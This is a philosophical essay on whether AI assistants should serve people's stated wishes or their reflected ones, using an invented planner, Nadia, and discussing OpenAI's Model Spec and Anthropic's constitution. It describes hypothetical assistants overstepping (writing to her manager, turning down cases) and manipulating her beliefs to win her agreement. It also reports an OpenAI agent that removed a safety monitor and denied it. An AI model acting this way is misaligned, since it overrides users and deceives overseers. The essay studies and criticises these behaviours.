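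On this view, reflection might be more like living a life than doing a calculation. It would take time, experience and other people, and would soon involve a whole society. Even a superintelligence might be unable to predict the result without simulating all of this in such detail that the simulated people mattered morally. So this view doesn't provide a quick way to build AI that serves reflected wishes today.

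It also relies on a present wish, the wish to work out one's values before acting on them, and gives that wish authority over all the person's other present wishes. Many people probably have this wish about some questions. Someone who just wants help with their invoices may have no plan to work out their true preference about them, and it is hard to see why they need one before their request counts.

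The order in which people encounter ideas may matter too. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* imagines an ideal facility for reflection where you could run experiments on copies of your younger self. You might learn what you would value if you had read the philosopher Derek Parfit after a certain blog rather than before it, or had met a social movement in San Francisco rather than Oxford. If the copies came to value different ends, full information alone wouldn't tell you which to follow.

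Carlsmith allows that much of this vagueness may be tolerable, just as some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs that takes. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so he can be confident that those would be mistakes. A reader of the essay suggested that people could also proceed in small steps, endorsing each before taking the next, and Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable process to defer to. The reader granted that even simple steps involve value judgements, because a person's conflicting desires may gain or lose influence along the way.

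This suggests that we have a fairly good reason to give someone's new wish about AI more weight if they would reach it by several quite different routes and accept each step as they came to it. If the wish depends on which book they read first, we don't have that reason, because a different book could have led them to want something else.

Carlsmith's last worry is about passivity. If someone believes they should do whatever they would do with full information, and they then get full information, their rule becomes circular: they should do whatever they would do now. At some point they have to make up their mind, which they can't do just by discovering something about themselves.

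A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could refuse to follow that self. What you would want under certain conditions is one more fact, and you still have to decide what to make of it. He therefore treats hypothetical selves as advisers, to be trusted more or less depending on how they came to be who they are. He admits that he can't fully explain why a choice guided by no standard isn't arbitrary. *you are not too irrational to know your preferences*, written by a therapist, makes a related argument against the idea that your wants might be invalid because someone "more rational" told you so.

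If we treat the reflected self as an adviser, the weight its wishes deserve depends on how they differ from yours. An adviser might tell you that your employer will fill any time you save. You can check that, and the advice is worth taking because you already want free time. If the adviser instead predicts that you would eventually stop wanting free time, you can ask for the reasons, but if they don't persuade you, the prediction alone gives you little reason to stop wanting it now.

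### Whether reflected wishes would agree

This would matter less if everyone's reflection led to the same conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it would. They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. MacAskill writes in a summary that he was surprised by how many people expect something like this, including some who don't believe in objective moral truths.

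Almost everyone wants health, wealth and autonomy. But Forethought's essay points out that these are useful for nearly any end, so agreement about them is little evidence that people share the same ends. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks getting what you want matters most can campaign for the same hospital. If technology later lets each of them aim directly at their end, the first might favour a state of uniform bliss in which people hardly want anything, while the second might see very little good in that state.

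This complicates the argument that AI should serve ends. If people's first answers mostly name means, people may also agree most on those answers. An AI system that helped everyone with their health and paperwork would have fewer opponents than one that pursued the ends people would name on reflection.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also think people may agree now because they have done so little moral reflection. With more reflection, their views could diverge, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

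Past moral change is weak evidence too. Views on slavery and the rights of women have moved in the same direction in many countries, but industrial economies may have favoured this change, or countries may have conformed to avoid conflict and make trade easier. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a revelation against it after heavy pressure from the United States government. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* likewise concludes that a historical trend towards agreement can't support moral realism (the view that there are objective moral truths) without a proper account of what caused the trend.

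If there are such truths, people might learn them and not care, or avoid learning them. If there aren't, Moorhouse and MacAskill think there are too many open choices for everyone to make the same ones. Even two people who want as much pleasure in the universe as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain should have them. They could also differ in how they reflect, for example in how much they count an elegant theory against a strong intuition.

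But they set a very demanding standard, which is the best use of everything humanity might ever reach, including other galaxies. At that scale, a small disagreement about what is best could leave one side without most of what it values. People who would disagree about how to use a galaxy may still agree about a malaria vaccine or a shorter working week.

*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* is more hopeful. It predicts a lot of agreement on questions such as whether it is wrong to enslave people, and less on questions such as whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. Disagreement on the second kind matters less, it argues, because people can choose different lives for themselves. That reasoning works for many wishes for AI, but not for those that depend on other people's choices, such as the translator's wish, described earlier, for clients who need her.

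One argument in the same discussion is that Catholicism is false and wouldn't survive reflection, so Catholics and people who value only pleasure needn't end up in conflict. Many Catholics would presumably predict the reverse. False beliefs about the world should become rarer as people learn more, and that would end some moral disagreements. But it wouldn't end those between people who agree on all the facts and still want different things.

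Some early readers of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* had another reason for hope, which the essay discusses in a footnote. They expected that after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want, especially people who resemble the readers as they are today. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this may be like a six-year-old's certainty that they and a classmate will be best friends forever. The reply is persuasive about people who have thought for a million years and redesigned their own minds, but less so about people who have thought for a month.

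In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse grants that some optimistic positions remain coherent. For instance, a person may only need their own "neck of the woods" to be as they like it and the rest of the future to contain nothing they find morally repugnant. Most people who want help with their email are probably closer to this position than to any view about galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in compromise than in agreement. If one group wants to preserve nature on Earth and another wants to fill distant galaxies with happy beings, each can have nearly everything it wants. Compromise can be harder between people whose ends are closer. Two people who both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods have little to offer each other. Parents may face the same problem over AI. If both care most about how their daughter learns to think, but after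 long reflection one wants her to have an AI tutor and the other wants her to grow up without one, they can't both get what they want.

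## What an AI should do with a wish that names a means

An AI system has to respond to a request today, whether or not anyone has shown that the person's reflected wish would be better. Suppose a town planner called Nadia (an invented example) tells an AI assistant, "Help me work twice as fast." The assistant can read her email, calendar and files, and can act on her behalf. Its designers could have given it any of four policies:

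- **Obey:** do what she asked.
- **Ask:** find out from her what the speed is for, and help with that.
- **Infer:** work out her end from what it knows about her, and serve that end.
- **Extrapolate:** serve what she would want after long reflection.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel gave a longer list of things an AI could be aligned with in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020): a person's instructions, expressed intentions, preferences as revealed by behaviour, informed preferences, or interests, or values. Obeying roughly corresponds to instructions, asking to intentions, and extrapolating to informed preferences. Inferring would draw partly on revealed preferences. "Interests" means what is objectively good for Nadia, whatever she would want, and "values" means what the AI morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

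Gabriel doesn't stop at informed preferences, partly because a well-informed person can still want to harm others. If Nadia works faster by skimming residents' objections to building projects, the residents are worse off, and under all four policies their interests count only if she cares about them. Gabriel concludes that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral views could all accept. The four policies only cover how to treat one person's wish when it mainly affects that person.

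### Obeying and asking

To obey Nadia, the assistant has to know what she means, and it can't get that from her words alone. "Twice as fast" could mean half the time per report or twice as many reports. A very literal assistant could achieve either by cancelling her site visits. Nadia would find out when an extension she had approved blocked a neighbour's light, which would harm them both. Even an assistant that understood her perfectly could fail her if her plan rested on a false belief, like the accountant's belief about her quota.

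*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* defends a more sensible kind of obedience for future human-level AI, called "do what I mean and check". It compares the AI to a good employee. When asked to prepare some reports for the first time, a good employee confirms which reports, where the information will come from and when they will be ready. When asked to sell more of one product, they don't do it by taking sales from another, because the boss might not want that. They also avoid plans that would prevent the boss from changing course, such as spending the whole budget for a European division before discussing it. An AI like this learns what people tend to mean by what they say, which is a smaller task than learning everything they want.

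The assistant needs to know even less in advance if it asks Nadia what the speed is for, but she has to know the answer, and the question mustn't suggest one. She might say she wants to get home earlier. The assistant could then point out that her department gives extra cases to whoever finishes early, and let her decide what to do about it. The main drawback is that answering takes time and patience. If the assistant asks about everything, she may start agreeing to whatever it suggests, and the questions will no longer protect her.

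A rough rule is to ask when

(1 − q) × L > c,

where q is the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, L is the loss from acting on a wrong guess, and c is the cost of asking. If the assistant is 90% sure which font Nadia wants and she could fix a mistake in a minute, guessing costs her 6 seconds on average, and a question that takes 30 seconds isn't worth it. If it is 90% sure that she wants fewer cases and a mistake would take 20 hours to put right, guessing costs her 2 hours on average, and it should ask.

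The rule assumes that her answer will be accurate, but the evidence on leading questions gives some reason to doubt this. It also ignores whether she would rather make the decision herself. As q approaches 1, the rule implies that the AI should act without her, no matter how large the decision is.

### Inferring and extrapolating

To infer Nadia's end, the assistant needs to know what she cares about and what would bring it about. Perhaps her calendar shows Tuesday visits to her father's care home, which she often cancels late in the afternoon. The assistant concludes that she wants to work faster so she can see him more, so it writes to her manager and turns down two cases. But she wanted those cases because they could lead to a promotion, which would help pay for the care home.

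Here the assistant was right that her father matters to her and wrong about how she planned to help him. This mistake could also be harder for her to spot than a badly written report, because it lies in an assumption the assistant never showed her. If the manager simply gave the cases to someone else, she might never learn why she wasn't promoted.

Better inference would prevent this mistake, but it wouldn't remove every objection. Even if the good employee is quite certain that the boss, deep down, wants a vacation, they won't arrange cover for the next month without asking, because the boss would probably dislike having the decision made for them. In Yudkowsky's discussion of how to help someone with inconsistent tastes in pizza, one of the unhelpful options is to give vegetarians pepperoni because they would enjoy the taste most. That would serve one of their ends at the expense of another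 they care about more.

Extrapolating requires all of this knowledge plus a specified process of reflection, a prediction of what Nadia would want after it, and a reason to let that override what she wants now. Enoch's challenge and the other disputes in the previous section concern the last requirement. Many Americans like the idea of an AI that follows people's considered wishes, but their approval doesn't help an AI predict what Nadia would want after reflection.

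Suppose the assistant predicts that after ten years of reading and conversation, Nadia would give up her planning job and grow vegetables. If it therefore neglects her reports and looks for allotments, her work suffers now for the sake of a future Nadia who may never exist, because she may never do the reading. She may also be unable to correct the assistant, because if she protests that she likes her job, it can treat the protest as another thing she would have outgrown.

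### How far to go on someone else's behalf

Yudkowsky, who proposed extrapolation for a superintelligence, set strict limits on its use between people. A helpful person, he writes, shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He argues that people aren't reliable enough at working out what others would want, and that they have an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision is final. Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. He accepts that society recognises some exceptions, such as parents and children, but calls them dangerous.

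This rule allows the assistant to tell Nadia about the extra cases, because she would immediately see why they matter, but not to slow her down based on what she would think in ten years.

Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a genie. Fred might make a dangerous wish and, when the genie tries to explain the danger, indignantly order it to stop talking back and obey. Yudkowsky doesn't think that giving Fred a genie that would then comply counts as helping him. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred that way and shooting him.

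Today's AI assistants can misjudge people as a friend can, and like the genie, they can act much faster and on a larger scale than a friend. For a request like Nadia's, the friend's rule seems right, because the worst likely result is a bad few months at work. The genie's case becomes relevant when someone asks for something that could kill them.

Yudkowsky's other limit, which lay behind the cheesecake example, is that an extrapolated wish should lose weight as its distance and spread grow, but much faster for "do this" than for "don't do that". If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to work out, an early version of the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

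For one person, the asymmetry makes sense when waiting does little harm and the action is hard to undo. If Nadia is about to sign a contract that permanently doubles her caseload, a fairly speculative worry that she'll regret it is enough to justify warning her, but not resigning for her.

But "don't" can also do harm. If an assistant refused to speed up Nadia's work because a wiser Nadia might regret the hurry, she could lose the job this year. The asymmetry therefore supports warnings and delays better than refusals, and supports them only if Nadia can still go ahead after hearing the warning.

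### Paternalism and manipulation

The paternalism objection is that knowing better doesn't give other people, or AI systems, the right to overrule an adult's choices about their own life. It applies even when the AI is right, since some people would turn down the perfect adviser described earlier.

The strength of the objection depends on what the AI does with its better judgement. Telling Nadia about the extra cases leaves her as free as before and better informed. Pressing the point every morning starts to interfere, and writing to her manager makes the decision for her. The AI could do any of these based on the same prediction about what she would want.

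The manipulation objection is that an AI that draws out a person's "real" wish can also shape it. Suppose designers score the assistant by whether Nadia eventually agrees with its account of what she wanted. It can score well either by understanding her or by changing her until the account is true. If it predicts that she would prefer a slower life and then fills her reading list with articles on burnout, she may sincerely come to agree. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a training process that rewards agreement would favour whatever produces it.

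The chatbot and choice blindness experiments described earlier make this a realistic worry. Chatbots briefly shifted people's values even when given neutral instructions, so asking isn't completely safe either. But a person can at least see the question and object to it.

Anthropic found a related pattern when it studied conversations that might weaken users' control over their own beliefs and decisions. In most of them, users repeatedly asked Claude for guidance on personal, emotionally charged matters. Users tended to like these conversations at the time, but to rate them poorly when they seemed to have acted on Claude's advice. Such conversations are rare but becoming more common. People whose decisions went badly may be more likely to come back and complain, so the poor ratings could exaggerate how often people regretted acting on the advice. Still, immediate approval seems a poor way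 to tell whether an AI has helped someone find out what they want or talked them into something.

Defenders of a more active AI can reply that doing exactly what people ask can fail them too. In another version of Yudkowsky's orange juice example, the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous and the person asking for it doesn't know, so bringing it wouldn't help them. Literal obedience also favours people who are good at foreseeing what could go wrong and putting it into words. An experienced manager might ask for "faster first drafts, with no change to site visits or consultation", whereas Nadia, who is tired and behind, typed only six words.

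This reply refutes pure obedience but doesn't justify extrapolation. Nearly everyone would want to know about the poison, so the friend's rule clearly allows a warning. Defenders of an AI that acts on Nadia's predicted change of ends would need a case in which a warning and a conversation are not enough. Some cases qualify, such as an emergency with no time to talk, but requests about work are rarely like that.

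### An assistant's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues reject the assumption that designers should look for the right set of preferences. They argue that preferences leave out much of the content of human values, and that people construct their preferences from values that can be impossible to measure on a single scale, so there may be no complete ranking to find. In the formal model used throughout, Nadia may have no U that fixes how many site visits are worth an evening with her father, in which case studying her for longer would not help the assistant find one.

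They propose that an AI should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate these standards. This explains the case of the boss's vacation better than the four policies do. The employee has correctly identified what the boss wants, but arranging the vacation would still be wrong because an employee shouldn't decide when the boss takes time off. A doctor, a personal trainer and a secretary who learned the same facts about Nadia could each properly act on them in different ways.

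Zhi-Xuan later worked with Joe Edelman and others on *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which extends the argument to institutions. Even an AI that perfectly follows its operator's intentions can produce bad results if the operator's goals conflict with what other people value. In Nadia's case, the real obstacle to her free evenings may be the department's practice of rewarding speed with more work, which an AI would not change by understanding her wishes better.

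The weakness of relying on roles is that the role of an AI assistant is only a few years old. Doctors have professional bodies, case law and a long history of arguments about when to overrule a patient, while the companies that sell AI assistants define most of the assistant's role.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the new version. Models should serve what people value, within OpenAI's boundaries and under human oversight, and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for models to go beyond the stated wish, and OpenAI wants them to use good judgement where instructions don't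 cover the situation.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes half of the change, which is that understanding a person's real aim now matters more than carrying out the literal instruction. A passage quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rejects literal obedience because it fails in cases that users didn't anticipate, but also rejects a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because that model would substitute its own judgement for theirs.

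OpenAI asks GPT to consider how a person might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For instance, someone might regret an angry email, or see that a harder choice better serves their deeper commitments. GPT can raise such points and help the person reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might decide "as a decision the user has already made".

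The argument about immature wishes assumes, without defending it, that if a reflected wish has authority, an AI may act on that wish before anyone has reflected. OpenAI addresses this gap by letting an AI use its prediction of what someone would want on reflection to start a conversation, but not to replace one. Mowshowitz's blunter summary is that the AI should warn people who are being idiots and then let them be idiots.

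According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also adds a subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform GPT's understanding of people's intentions. GPT may take a particular perspective when someone explicitly asks for it, but shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they'd like to hear. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

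In March 2026, OpenAI explained why it doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It argued that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging morality at a very broad level. It said it wanted to avoid this for the sake of human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) takes a somewhat different approach. To be helpful, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and pay attention to the goals and unstated standards behind them. It should also respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and care about their wellbeing, including in the long term. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy.

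According to the constitution, whether it is healthy for a person to rely on Claude depends partly on whether they would endorse that reliance if they thought about it. Some people who ask for code may want to learn programming, while others may not. To guard against manipulation, Anthropic also says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This check would catch the reading list about burnout, provided that Claude recognised what it was doing.

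Both companies want more than obedience, but neither wants a model to act on what a person would want after long reflection. Anthropic goes a little further beyond the stated wish, because Claude has to weigh a person's long-term wellbeing in its own right. OpenAI relies more on a chain of command that determines whose instructions apply. Mowshowitz describes this as a contrast between rules of action and an emphasis on character, and thinks the revision widened it. For Nadia's request, the difference would probably be small. Either model should help her work faster and could mention the extra cases. If she had once told Claude that she wanted to become a better writer, it would have a clearer reason to offer to coach her instead of writing every report.

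Respect for autonomy is itself a choice of values. An article in Lawfare criticises Anthropic for having Claude treat the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. Someone who thinks families should decide together how much each member works might not want an assistant to treat their working hours as a purely personal decision. But an assistant that consulted the family without being asked would be guessing that the person held this view, and a wrong guess would be a serious intrusion.

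Both documents describe intended behaviour. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, which covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin notes that the week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A model that does this can't yet be trusted to tell people when it has acted on its own idea of what they want.

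Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples give little guidance in difficult cases because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once. The angry email is fairly easy, since waiting an hour does little harm and most people would be grateful for the suggestion. A harder case would be Nadia three months later. She has heard about the extra cases, has told the assistant to stop asking what the speed is for, and has since cancelled every visit to her father. By the friend's rule, her earlier answer settled the matter, but she gave it before she had missed twelve Tuesdays with him. The assistant could reasonably mention the missed visits once, because they are new information about the effects of her plan. If she replies that she knows, it should continue with the reports.
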